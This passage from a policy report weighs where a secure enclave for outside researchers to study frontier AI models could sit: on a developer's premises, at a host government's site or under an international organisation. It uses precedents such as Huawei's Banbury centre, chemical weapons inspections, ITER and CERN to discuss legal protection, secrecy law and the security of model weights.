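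The centre also depended on Huawei, its owner, for hardware and for its director's authority. Six of its nine hardware requests in 2020 arrived late. The letter in which Huawei delegated authority to the director expired on 20 December, and Huawei was slow to renew it. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's choice of products that year, and the HCSEC Oversight Board protested that no contract should do so. The board judged that the late hardware and the expired letter had done no harm in 2020, but a company that wanted to obstruct the centre's work could have used either.

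The United States, which had no part in the arrangement, caused the worst disruption. In May 2019 it put Huawei's British company on its Entity List, a register of organisations that face trade restrictions, and the centre's productivity suffered. Huawei and the NCSC eventually moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list, because they saw no other way to keep it running. An enclave that relied on imported chips could be disrupted in the same way.

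#### How far the comparison goes

Britain had advantages that an international body would lack. Huawei wanted to sell to British networks, so the government could make market access depend on the centre's work. The centre was also on British soil, outside Huawei's home state, and a single government vetted everyone in it. An enclave in California with researchers from ten countries would need other leverage over the developer, and the ten governments would have to accept each other's security checks or agree on a common check.

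Other companies have opened rooms where governments can read their source code. Microsoft opened one in Brussels in 2015, and Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened one in Zurich in 2018. These rooms suggest that companies will show valuable secrets to foreign officials when sales depend on it. But reading code on a company's screen is much less intrusive than running experiments on its most valuable model for months.

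### Protection that visitors can carry with them

States can agree by treaty to protect researchers on private premises and pass laws that require the company to let them in, so the researchers need not depend entirely on a contract with the owner. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works roughly like this. Its inspectors work for an international organisation in The Hague and visit commercial chemical plants that remain private property under local law.

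Part II of the Convention's Verification Annex gives inspectors protections mostly borrowed from diplomatic law. The state they are visiting may not arrest them, and its courts may not try them for crimes while they are in the country. After they leave, they keep immunity for their official acts. Officials may not enter the team's living quarters or offices. The team's papers, correspondence and records are inviolable, and it may send coded messages to its headquarters. The organisation's Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity if the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the Convention's work.

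If an AI treaty copied these terms, visiting researchers' locked office in a data centre would probably be inviolable, but the server hall next door would not. Police could then seize the developer's machines but not the researchers' notebooks.

Samples are less fully protected. Inspectors may carry samples and approved equipment without interference, subject to the Convention's other rules. Under those rules, representatives of the plant or the state usually take the sample while inspectors watch, and the state may keep part of it. Officials may also check the inspectors' equipment when it arrives. When the United States ratified the Convention in 1997, it went further and insisted that no sample taken on its territory could go to a foreign laboratory. A government that will not send chemical samples abroad for analysis is unlikely to let foreign inspectors take away part of a frontier model.

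Protecting researchers conflicts with protecting the model's weights. If researchers' papers and devices are inviolable, guards cannot search them at the exit, and a researcher could carry out a copy of the model on a small drive. A treaty could resolve this by protecting papers only inside the researchers' office and by allowing nothing electronic to leave except through a channel that both sides inspect. Researchers would lose some privacy, but only when they leave.

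The Convention's rules on secrecy are less useful as a model. When one state demands a surprise inspection of another, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. Inspectors can still search for nerve agents without those computers, but researchers need computer access to study an AI model.

Chemical inspections are also short, with a limit of 24 hours at many commercial plants and usually 96 hours at plants that handle more dangerous chemicals. The INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, is a better precedent for long-term visitors. It let each side keep up to thirty inspectors permanently at one of the other's plants. The Americans were stationed at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and the Soviets at a plant in Magna, Utah, where Hercules,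 a private contractor, had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. The arrangement lasted from 1988 to 2001.

An annex to the treaty's inspection protocol gave these residents much the same protection as chemical inspectors have now. They could not be arrested or tried, and their homes, offices and papers were inviolable. They watched the gates and the perimeter and could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no right to roam the workshops. Legal protection did not give them physical control. In March 1990, during a dispute over a new X-ray machine at Votkinsk, Soviet officials sent missiles out of the plant before the Americans could scan them.

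Rival governments have kept protected residents at a private contractor's gate for years, but nobody seems to have tried this with residents who work every day on the contractor's most valuable secret.

### The case for this site

A facility on the developer's premises is attractive mainly because the model's weights hardly have to be moved. Every additional copy has to be guarded, and someone could steal one during a transfer. A developer that already stores its model securely could add a room and some terminals without sending a copy anywhere.

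A facility on the developer's premises could also start soon, because a voluntary version needs a contract and a secure room rather than the treaty and host that a new international organisation would need. *Frontier AI Auditing* already recommends sharing some information on site with part of an audit team under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The developer has the computers that a frontier model needs and the engineers who know its quirks. Apollo's principle of equal access for internal and external testers is easiest to apply where the internal testers work.

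Each developer would need its own enclave, so researchers who wanted to compare models from four companies would have to get through four sets of contracts and security checks, and might not be allowed to carry data between enclaves. Charnock and colleagues also warn that supervising outsiders takes staff time, which developers may not have to spare. They suggest common standards and a dedicated liaison at each company, which would help but would not make the sites interchangeable.

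### The five questions at this site

The developer's staff can enter the facility at any time, and host-state police can enter with a warrant. Researchers need the developer's permission. A treaty could bar host-state officials from the researchers' office through protections like those given to international inspectors. It should also bar the developer's staff, because rules modelled on diplomatic law bind the host state but not a landlord such as the developer.

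The most serious scientific objection to this site is that the developer can watch the researchers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets, such as test questions that a developer must not see in advance, and the logs would reveal them.

The EU deals with this by letting the Commission have the logging switched off. That would suit a regulator's short evaluation, but in an enclave the logs would also provide evidence if somebody stole the weights. It might be better to seal the logs and open them only on a specific suspicion, though the developer would have to trust whoever controlled access to them. Double-blind evaluation, as in the Gemini trial, avoids the problem for question-and-answer tests but not for work on the weights.

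At first, only the developer can vouch that the model is the real one, so it could substitute a different model. Researchers could compare a cryptographic hash of the enclave's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, with a hash of the weights in the developer's public service. But if the developer's staff compute both hashes, the researchers still have to trust the staff. To avoid this, the researchers would need to compute the hashes themselves, with access to the machines that serve customers. The EU's rules at least envisage access to such infrastructure.

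Even then, a matching hash would not reveal whether the company had a more capable model it had never declared. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The two highest are not yet feasible. For now, outsiders would have to trust the developer to some extent if an enclave were on its premises, and the long struggle to match source code with products at Banbury suggests that this could last for years.

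The contract determines who can hold back findings, and the developer will probably draft it. At the Banbury centre, an encouraging precedent, board members had to keep company information confidential, but GCHQ could settle disagreements and the government's National Security Adviser decided who received the reports. An enclave's contract could similarly let the developer remove specified secrets within a fixed period, and leave the decision to publish with the researchers' institution.

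The developer can cut off researchers' access immediately by revoking their badges. Its home state can also order it to exclude people, as the American order on Anthropic's models did in June 2026. A contract could require several months' notice and a payment for early termination. These terms would discourage a developer from evicting researchers shortly before an awkward publication, but would not stop one that expected the findings to cost it more than the payment.

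Treaty status would offer more protection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that has been notified of an inspection may not demand the removal of an inspector on the team. A similar rule could protect researchers in the middle of a project, though the home state would have to bind itself as well as the developer. The weights would still be on the developer's machines, so a government willing to break the treaty could have the company disconnect the terminals without touching any papers or entering any offices.

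## A facility on a host government's site

A host government could put the enclave in one of its own buildings, such as a national laboratory or a defence research site. The developer would give the government a working copy of the weights, its most valuable product. Government staff would then run the machines, guard the doors and keep the logs, so the developer could no longer end a project it found awkward by revoking badges.

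If the host is the developer's home state, the company hands its model to a government that could already give it orders and search its offices. Otherwise, a second government gains the power to seize the model.

### When the host is a third state

A third state can host only what the home state lets it have. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked American developers to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, Stan reports. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. By then Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model to the institute, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Washington relented in October, but researchers cannot plan a two-year project around access that stops and starts.

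An enclave with its own copy of the weights would be in a stronger position than the institute was, because the United States could withhold the next model but could not easily recover one already in Britain. For the same reason, the United States would probably be more cautious about letting the weights leave.

### What a government site adds

Governments know how to protect secrets from other governments. They have armed guards, staff with security clearance, and classified networks with no connection to the internet. They can also enforce secrecy laws, with penalties much heavier than those for breaching a confidentiality agreement.

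The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the US government's small AI testing centre. Some tests would need the model weights themselves, so the centre would have a core facility cut off from outside networks, with the strict tier of protection described in the SL5 standard. The computers could be modest, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips. The whole centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. National laboratories could lend secure computers until the facility is ready.

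A government site also allows tests that would be unlawful almost anywhere else. For example, to find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, testers need to know which of its answers are right, and that knowledge is secret.

Security clearance is a problem for an international body. The United States normally grants it only to citizens. Government laboratories admit foreign scientists, but mostly to their open areas, and the host government would probably keep a frontier model in a closed area.

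### How British secrecy law would bind a visiting researcher

Suppose Britain hosts the enclave, and a researcher from a French government institute works there on an American company's model. The main law she would need to worry about is the *National Security Act 2023*, which applies to foreigners as well as British citizens. The Home Office's *National Security Act Factsheet* (2023) describes the act as a response to hostile activity by states, including espionage.

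#### Protected information

The Act makes it a crime to obtain, copy, keep or disclose protected information for a purpose that the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Information is protected, whether or not it is marked secret, if access to it is restricted "in any way" to protect the country's safety or interests, or if it would be reasonable to expect such a restriction. Weights on a government server would probably qualify if officials limited access for national security, but not if they did so only to protect the developer's profits.

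#### Trade secrets

A separate offence covers trade secrets and carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. A trade secret is information that experts in the field do not generally know, that would lose commercial value if they did, and that its holder could be expected to keep confidential. The weights of an unreleased model easily fit this definition. Prosecutors must show that the researcher had no permission and that she knew this or ought to have known it, but they do not have to show any harm to Britain. The developer is presumably the one entitled to give permission, but its contract with the host should say so. Otherwise a researcher could argue that the laboratory's director had allowed her to take a copy.

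#### The link to a foreign power

Both offences require a link to a foreign power. The link exists if, for example, a foreign government directs the conduct, or if the researcher intends it to benefit one. An agency of a foreign government counts as a foreign power, so copying the weights for her own institute in Paris would be enough. If she copied them for a private competitor with no state backing, prosecutors would have to use ordinary criminal law.

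The Act's list of foreign powers does not include international organisations, so a researcher who sent a restricted finding to the AI body's own headquarters would probably not commit either offence unless she meant a member government to benefit. That exception could cover many cases, because member governments set up the body to benefit from its findings.

She might even break the law by doing what her government sent her to do. She might discover that the model can attack software French hospitals rely on, and British officials might restrict the finding while they protect their own hospitals. If she then telephoned Paris about it, she would be disclosing protected information to a foreign power. Her main defence would be that her purpose did not prejudice British interests. In *Chandler v DPP*, a 1960s case about protesters who planned to block an air base, the House of Lords held that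 the government, not a jury, decides what the country's defence interests require. That case concerned an older law, but courts would probably read the new one similarly. Britain would rarely want to try an ally's scientist, and a prosecution would need the Attorney General's consent, but the possibility might still keep her from calling.

The older Official Secrets Act 1989 applies even when no foreign power is involved. Under it, government contractors can face up to two years in prison for damaging disclosures about matters such as defence and international relations. If a minister certifies an agreement with a foreign government or an international organisation, people who work under that agreement also count as government contractors. Before sending anyone, participating states would want to know whether the minister intended to do this.

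#### Prohibited places

The building can also be a "prohibited place" under the *National Security Act 2023*. Section 7 includes Crown land used for defence and sites that the intelligence agencies use. An enclave in an ordinary ministry building would not qualify automatically, but section 8 lets a minister designate other land and buildings, taking into account what information they hold. A building that holds frontier models would be an obvious candidate. Ministers have used the section 8 power for nuclear sites, in the *National Security (Prohibited Places) (Civil Nuclear) Regulations 2023*, and for a single site, in the *National Security Act 2023 (Prohibited Place) Regulations 2024*.

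Anyone who enters, inspects or approaches a prohibited place for a purpose prejudicial to the United Kingdom faces up to 14 years in prison. The offence requires no link to a foreign power. Entering a prohibited place without authorisation is a lesser crime, whatever the purpose. The French researcher could commit it by walking into a server hall that her pass did not cover, or by coming back for her notebooks after the host had withdrawn the pass. On a company's premises in England, the same conduct would usually be trespass, a civil matter.

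### Models that governments already host or test

At least one developer has already put a leading model on a classified government network. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, announced a partnership with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network and by August was running OpenAI's o3 on it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, Microsoft would help deploy the models, and scientists from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the system.

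This shows that a developer will let a valuable model leave its own machines if it trusts the host. But the conditions were unusually easy. The host was OpenAI's home government, which was also a customer, and the users were American weapons scientists who wanted the model as a tool for national security research. Los Alamos is therefore a precedent for housing a model, but not for letting outsiders examine its internal workings.

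Governments also test models without housing them. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

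The new agreements in that title date from May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* notes that they allow developers to supply models with reduced safeguards or none. This is among the kinds of access Apollo Research asks for, and it suggests that developers will give a government testing body more than they give most private evaluators. The renegotiation is less reassuring for an international project, because a host that changes its priorities after an election can also change the terms of access.

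#### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gives American intelligence officials a larger part in testing AI models. Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

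Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order requires protection of the developer's intellectual property and safeguards against disloyal insiders. It does not authorise compulsory licensing or specify where the testing takes place.

Formally, then, a developer may refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial machinery it sets up. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has since rejected or pulled back several models,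 and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

Outsiders cannot easily judge how the system works. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the detailed framework on 3 August without disclosing the document or the tests. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It also objects that the order contains no criteria for trusted partners. An international research body would have no way of knowing whether it could become a trusted partner.

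### The state's power over findings

A government may want to keep researchers' findings quiet, as happened in a dispute over cryptography in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei reports that the companies had been discussing their progress privately with the administration since the summer, and that officials feared China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause this line of research, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

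In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies announced no pause and cited with approval a leading cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But the companies had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods (Anthropic, 2026), and they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Three days later, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026). The accounts conflict over what the government asked for, but they leave little doubt that it influenced what the public learned and when.

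All this involved findings that belonged to private companies. Under the executive order that has governed American classified information since 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A discovery by a company's staff on the company's own machines usually falls outside those categories, so officials had to rely largely on persuasion. If the discovery were made on a government computer, it would probably fall within them, and the government could classify it and prosecute anyone who published it. The order forbids classifying information to hide embarrassment, and it protects basic research that has no clear connection to national security, but the government seeking to classify a finding also applies those rules.

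Delaying publication can be justified. If the facility published a way to break encryption before banks had replaced it, thieves could use it against them. But banks in the other participating states use the same encryption, and during the delay the host could repair its own systems while its partners remained exposed, or let its intelligence service exploit the weakness against them. A treaty could require the host to inform every participating state's security agency within a fixed time, even if publication has to wait. Some hosts would refuse such a clause, and it would be better to find that out before choosing the site.

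### What a developer and a participating state would have to accept

Host officials could enter whenever their own law allowed. The developer's engineers would need the host's permission, and possibly its security clearance, to repair their own model. The host could shut out a participating state's researchers entirely, because it can refuse a visa, a clearance or a badge without explaining why. If the host is also the home state, foreign researchers may need an export licence as well. A treaty could reduce this risk by having the host approve a list of researchers in advance and promise not to remove anyone mid-project except for misconduct. No government is likely to give up vetting, though, and a state whose nationals all fail it would receive only reports written by others.

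The host could also end the work overnight by closing the building. A developer would have less power to interrupt research than at its own site, because the facility's copy of the model would keep running without the developer's help. The developer could still refuse to supply new versions.

The host, rather than the developer, would monitor the researchers, and its security staff would read the logs. This removes the main scientific objection to a site on the developer's premises. But a participating state that sent researchers to check whether a model could attack its power grid would reveal to the host, and perhaps to the host's intelligence service, where it thought the grid was weak.

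A host that is also the home state is well placed to verify the model, because it can order the developer to open the servers that the public uses and then compare the weights there with the enclave's copy. A third state would need the developer's cooperation. In either case, other participating states would have to trust the host's findings, and they might hesitate if the host was proud of its AI industry and wanted the model to look safe. They would be more confident if their own specialists could join the comparison.

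The developer will probably worry most about the copy of its model, which the host government could use for its own purposes or pass to a domestic competitor. The developer might never find out, and if it did, it would have to seek a remedy in that government's courts. Secrecy law would not help much, because the officials who administer it would be the ones who had taken the model.

### Whether the security is worth the dependence

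The main argument for a government site is security, which few companies or new international bodies could match. If foreign intelligence services are the main threat to frontier models, it makes sense to keep the models where governments keep other secrets. The host could start with existing laboratories and would not have to wait for a treaty. Its criminal law would deter misconduct by researchers who might not fear a lawsuit. Because the host has its own budget, researchers would not depend on the developer for computers and staff time.

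One objection is that the host's politics would influence the science. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials of the American testing centre were being asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried the story under a headline about concerns for that independence. A host could offer to put the enclave under a separate board with fixed terms, or to hand the assessments to independent research centres, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests for the NSA's tests. Those safeguards would help against quiet interference, but a determined president or prime minister could probably still get around them.

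Another objection is to rules that outsiders cannot read. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the American order, whose threshold is classified, with the EU's AI Act, a public statute that sets out the regulator's powers. This suggests that a host should publish its rules for admission, access and disclosure, even if some results must stay secret. But RUSI also observes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator and could use what it learns against them. A host would therefore do better to run the enclave through an agency that cannot fine the developer.

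Exclusion is the hardest objection to answer, because vetting, closed networks and secrecy law secure the site by keeping people out, especially foreigners. Close allies can get around this by recognising each other's clearances, as some already do for shared intelligence work. A body that wanted both American and Chinese researchers could not rely on this, and each side would have reason to suspect any site the other guarded.

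## A facility on an international organisation's premises

American and Chinese researchers might both accept a building that neither government guards. An international organisation could run the enclave on its own premises, keep the weights on its own machines and choose the researchers. The host state's police would need the organisation's consent to enter, and the developer's staff would be visitors.

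The organisation would still need electricity, a fire service, visas and protection from spies, and it would depend on the host state for most of these. Its agreement with the host has to keep the host's officials off the premises normally, but let the relevant ones in when something goes wrong.

### How a research body gets protected status

An international membership does not by itself protect a research body from the host country's authorities. A foundation in Geneva with scientists from forty countries is still a Swiss foundation, and police with a warrant can search it unless Switzerland has agreed otherwise.

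International organisations traditionally start with a founding treaty and then sign a headquarters agreement with the host state. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) left privileges and immunities to separate agreements with each member state. Switzerland signed one in 1955, but a protocol offering similar privileges in non-host member states came only in 2004. An AI body would need this wider protection sooner, because its staff would carry notes and laptops through many countries.

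National courts have to recognise the status too. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, belongs to an organisation with seven members: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European nuclear energy community. France is not a member in its own right. Grammatico-Vidal explains in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* that French courts ignore immunities that have not been properly introduced into French law, and that Euratom's signature might not have been enough to do this. The headquarters agreement, which the French parliament approved in 2008, removed that doubt.

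Some states have a statute that lets the government grant protected status directly. Under the US International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, the president can designate an organisation that the United States has joined under a treaty or an act of Congress. President George W. Bush designated ITER in 2007 because the United States had not joined the other members' agreement on ITER's privileges. The Act protects a designated organisation's property from search and confiscation and makes its archives inviolable. But a president can revoke the designation at any time and for any reason, so an enclave in the United States should also be protected by a treaty.

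Switzerland's Host State Act of 2007 covers a wider range of bodies. It allows the government to protect institutions that resemble intergovernmental organisations and have international recognition, which can come from a political declaration by a group of states. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, is legally a Swiss foundation with vaccine manufacturers on its board, and it has had a headquarters agreement since 2009. This form might suit an AI body with developers on its board, since companies cannot normally join a treaty organisation. However, the protection would apply only in Switzerland.

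Protocol No. 7 to the EU treaties makes the European Union's premises and archives inviolable in every member state. The Union can extend this protection to a joint undertaking, a research body that it sets up with partners such as companies. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) recommends a joint undertaking for a European AI laboratory, on the grounds that a treaty organisation would take too long to create. It notes that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing undertaking, was operating ten months after it was proposed. The AI laboratory would build models rather than study private developers' models, but an enclave could use the same legal form.

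An EU body would also have the protection of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 Slovenian police seized European Central Bank documents while searching Slovenia's central bank, and in December 2020 the court ruled that Slovenia had violated the Union's archives. The ruling came four years after the search, but it was binding. An EU body would be politically difficult, however, because the EU also regulates the developers. American companies would be lending their models to a body connected to the authority that can fine them, and the American and Chinese governments would have little say in how the facility was run.

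### A place inside an existing organisation

A new body can also operate under the legal status of an existing one. The Open Quantum Institute, which promotes worldwide access to quantum computers, has done this at CERN for a pilot phase from 2024 to 2026. Under CERN's template contract for the institute's partners, the *Open Quantum Institute Framework Agreement*, CERN is the signatory, so the institute needs no legal personality of its own. Disputes go to arbitration in Geneva, and nothing in the contract waives CERN's immunity. Visiting staff remain employees of the institutions that sent them, and CERN's Director-General decides whether they may enter the site.

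Several of these terms would be awkward for an enclave. Either side can end the contract with three months' notice, although projects already under way normally continue. Confidentiality lasts five years from the date of disclosure. Neither party is liable to the other for lost profits, which would be hard for a company to accept if its model might leak. The institute can accept such terms because it asks much less of its partners. The quantum computers are available through the cloud, so their owners do not have to hand anything over.

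CERN's Convention is a further obstacle. It rules out work for military requirements and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. A team that had found a way to make a model write cyberweapons could not simply release its findings. The Convention also limits CERN largely to nuclear and particle physics, and every member state must accept any amendment. An enclave would fit better in an organisation that already handles secrets, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, though it too would need a new mandate.

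### ITER: French safety law on immune premises

ITER's founders wanted an independent organisation, but France would not exempt a nuclear reactor from its safety rules. Article 14 of the ITER Agreement therefore requires ITER to observe French law on public and occupational health and safety, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, nuclear substances, the environment and "protection from acts of malevolence". Under Article 12, ITER's immunities do not reduce this duty. The Agreement accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006).

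Under the headquarters agreement, printed in the French Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi adopté par le Sénat, autorisant l'approbation de l'accord* (2008), ITER's buildings and documents are inviolable, and French officials ordinarily need the Director-General's consent to enter. But ITER and France agree inspection programmes in advance, and the Director-General counts as having consented to every visit within them. Each programme sets a minimum and a maximum number of visits, some of them unannounced. For nuclear safety, the initial range was five to ten a year. Consent is also automatic in a fire or similar emergency. If French inspectors find a fault, consent is automatic until both sides agree that ITER has fixed it.

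Besides inspecting ITER, French authorities can impose temporary measures if it breaks the safety rules and the two sides cannot agree on a remedy in time. In an emergency they can order the reactor to stop. If the danger is serious and imminent, they can act without waiting for talks. Licensing also gives France some control. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator withheld approval for the next stage of the reactor's assembly because it was not satisfied with ITER's answers on radiation shielding and other matters.

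ITER therefore shows that inviolable premises can coexist with regular inspection by the host. What the host can inspect depends on which areas of its law the agreement keeps in force, which for ITER are listed in Article 14. If an enclave's agreement kept the host's law on "AI safety" in force, the host's AI regulator could claim a right to inspect the model. In an EU country, that might let in the AI Office, which developers are already reluctant to admit. A narrower list, covering fire, electricity, cooling and working conditions, would let inspectors check the building without seeing the model's weights.

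### CERN: one laboratory in two countries

CERN began on Swiss territory and expanded into France in 1965. According to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (Saury, 2018), a report to the French Senate, 82.7% of CERN's land is in France. The main site at Meyrin, where most of the researchers work, is split almost evenly between the two countries.

The 1955 agreement between CERN and the Swiss government bars Swiss officials from the premises without the Director-General's express consent (Conseil fédéral suisse, 1955). Unlike the UN's Convention, it has a security exception, which preserves Switzerland's right to take "toutes les précautions utiles", or all useful precautions, for its own security. If the government uses this right, it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on measures that protect the laboratory's interests. The exception has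 caused little difficulty for a particle accelerator, but a host that came to see a frontier model as a security threat could read the same words as permission to seize it. An enclave's agreement should therefore specify which precautions the host may take and rule out copying the weights.

A treaty between the two hosts, the Conseil fédéral suisse's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), applies Swiss law on the Swiss part of the site and French law on the French part. If somebody commits an offence on the French side and flees to the Swiss side, French police can follow in an urgent case, arrest the suspect and seize evidence, though they must respect CERN's rights. They then hand the suspect and the evidence to Swiss officers, who can hold the suspect for 48 hours while they wait for France's request. A French citizen who commits an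 offence on the Swiss side faces a French court under French law, and the reverse applies to Swiss citizens. At a site with these rules, two researchers of different nationalities who stole a model together could be tried in different courts.

Practical problems took decades to resolve. Contractors working on both sides of the border did not know which country's labour law to follow. The host states agreed on a rule in 2010 after CERN complained, according to the Assemblée nationale. Saury describes a legal gap over ambulances and fire crews that crossed the border on their own initiative. A three-way agreement, announced in the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Signing of the agreement between Switzerland, France and CERN on mutual support* (2016), helped close that gap more than fifty years after the site spread into France.

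Radiation safety is the most useful part of CERN's experience. Until 2010 France and Switzerland each had separate arrangements with the laboratory, although the accelerators form a single machine. CERN (2010) put to its Council a draft agreement under which the laboratory writes one set of rules for the whole site and both regulators certify that the rules are as protective as their own. The regulators agree on their visits with CERN and can make them jointly. The final version, published by the Conseil fédéral suisse (2010), took effect in September 2011. Under the draft, a host state concerned for its security can ask CERN to suspend operations, whereas France can order ITER to suspend its operations.

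Placing an enclave across a border would mostly add paperwork with a second host country. It might appeal to people who want to keep any one state from controlling the enclave, but the computers that hold a model could fit into a single hall, which would be in one country or the other.

### What the headquarters agreement would have to cover

The agreement should begin with a map showing whether the organisation's premises include the generators, the cooling plant, the cable ducts and the loading bay, because inviolability covers only the premises. If the facility rented two floors of an office block, police could enter the landlord's plant room and switch off the power without breaching the agreement.

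The agreement should also specify who may enter in an emergency. ITER's rule of automatic consent in a fire is sensible, but a host that wanted the weights could fake an emergency to get in. The agreement could limit the consent to fire and medical crews, end it when the danger passes, and require the machines to shut down and lock before the doors open. The enclave could write its own safety rules for the host to certify, as CERN does, with a fixed number of inspections, as at ITER.

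ITER's negotiators gave much of their attention to power and network supply. The host has to provide land free of charge, cooling water, a high-capacity network link, and a grid connection that can deliver 120 megawatts continuously and up to 500 megawatts in pulses. An enclave would need far less power. The 512 chips at the top of the Federation of American Scientists' estimate for a testing centre would draw roughly one megawatt with cooling. The organisation could supply that from its own generators for weeks, so the host could not easily coerce it by cutting the power. The machines that hold the weights would be offline, but researchers would need an ordinary network connection for their other work, and the agreement should protect it from interception.

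France is not allowed to censor ITER's official communications, and an organisation running an enclave would want the same protection for its mail. But host officials then couldn't open its parcels to look for a stolen drive. The organisation would have to search its own outgoing mail, and developers would probably want to see how it did so before they sent a model.

Whether the enclave is international in practice depends on visas. Switzerland agreed in 1955 to ease entry for anyone CERN called to the laboratory in an official capacity, whatever their nationality, and not to apply its immigration restrictions to them. At ITER, visiting researchers with a special identity card need no work or residence permit while they do research for the organisation. ITER's headquarters agreement does not give them the staff's immunity for official acts, although some might qualify for similar protection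 as experts. Most researchers at an enclave would be visitors, so its agreement with the host state should set out their legal position clearly.

A host state may not keep such promises. In 2025 the United States refused visas to Palestinian officials who wanted to attend the UN General Assembly in New York, despite its duty under the headquarters agreement not to obstruct their travel. Here too, approving a list of researchers in advance would limit the harm from a broken promise, especially if the approval lasted several years.

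Finally, the agreement must cover closure. Either Switzerland or CERN can end their agreement on two years' notice if they fail to agree on changes. ITER's treaty runs for 35 years, after which the organisation hands the reactor and a fund for dismantling it to France. An enclave should instead leave the host nothing that could run a model. The premises would have to stay inviolable, even after the notice period expired, until witnesses from the developer and the member states had watched the organisation destroy its disks.

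### What the host must still provide

An international organisation has guards but no army, police force or counter-intelligence service, so it depends on its host country for that protection. In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers parked a hire car next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. The organisation was investigating the nerve agent that had poisoned a former Russian spy in England. Dutch military intelligence caught the four men and expelled them the same day.

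Inviolability did not affect the outcome, because the Russians never needed to enter the building. The organisation's own guards could hardly have identified them or searched their car. Four years later the Dutch stopped another Russian intelligence officer, who was using a false Brazilian identity, when he arrived to start an internship at the International Criminal Court. The Dutch would have had to admit him under an agreement that obliged the host to let in everyone the enclave invited. A better agreement would include a narrow exception that let the host refuse named people if it showed its evidence to the organisation's head.

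A host country's intelligence service that can catch spies near the facility can also spy on the facility itself. In 2013 *Der Spiegel*, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the American NSA had broken into the video-conferencing system at the UN's headquarters in New York. The organisation should therefore let the host guard the street but buy, install and test its own locks and computers. Some of that equipment would come from countries that could cut off the supply.

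Military attack is harder still to guard against. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Those were commercial buildings, but a headquarters agreement would not have stopped the drones, because it binds only the organisation and its host. The organisation could keep an encrypted copy of its research in another country. Asking the developer to replace lost weights would be safer than keeping a second copy of them.

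### Choosing the host state

Governments compete to host prestigious laboratories, which can cause delay. By December 2003 the ITER negotiations were deadlocked between Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan, and according to the European Commission, the parties did not settle on Cadarache until June 2005. In return for conceding the site, Japan received the first Director-General's post and its own research facilities. An AI body could avoid some of this by agreeing on the selection criteria before any state offered a site.

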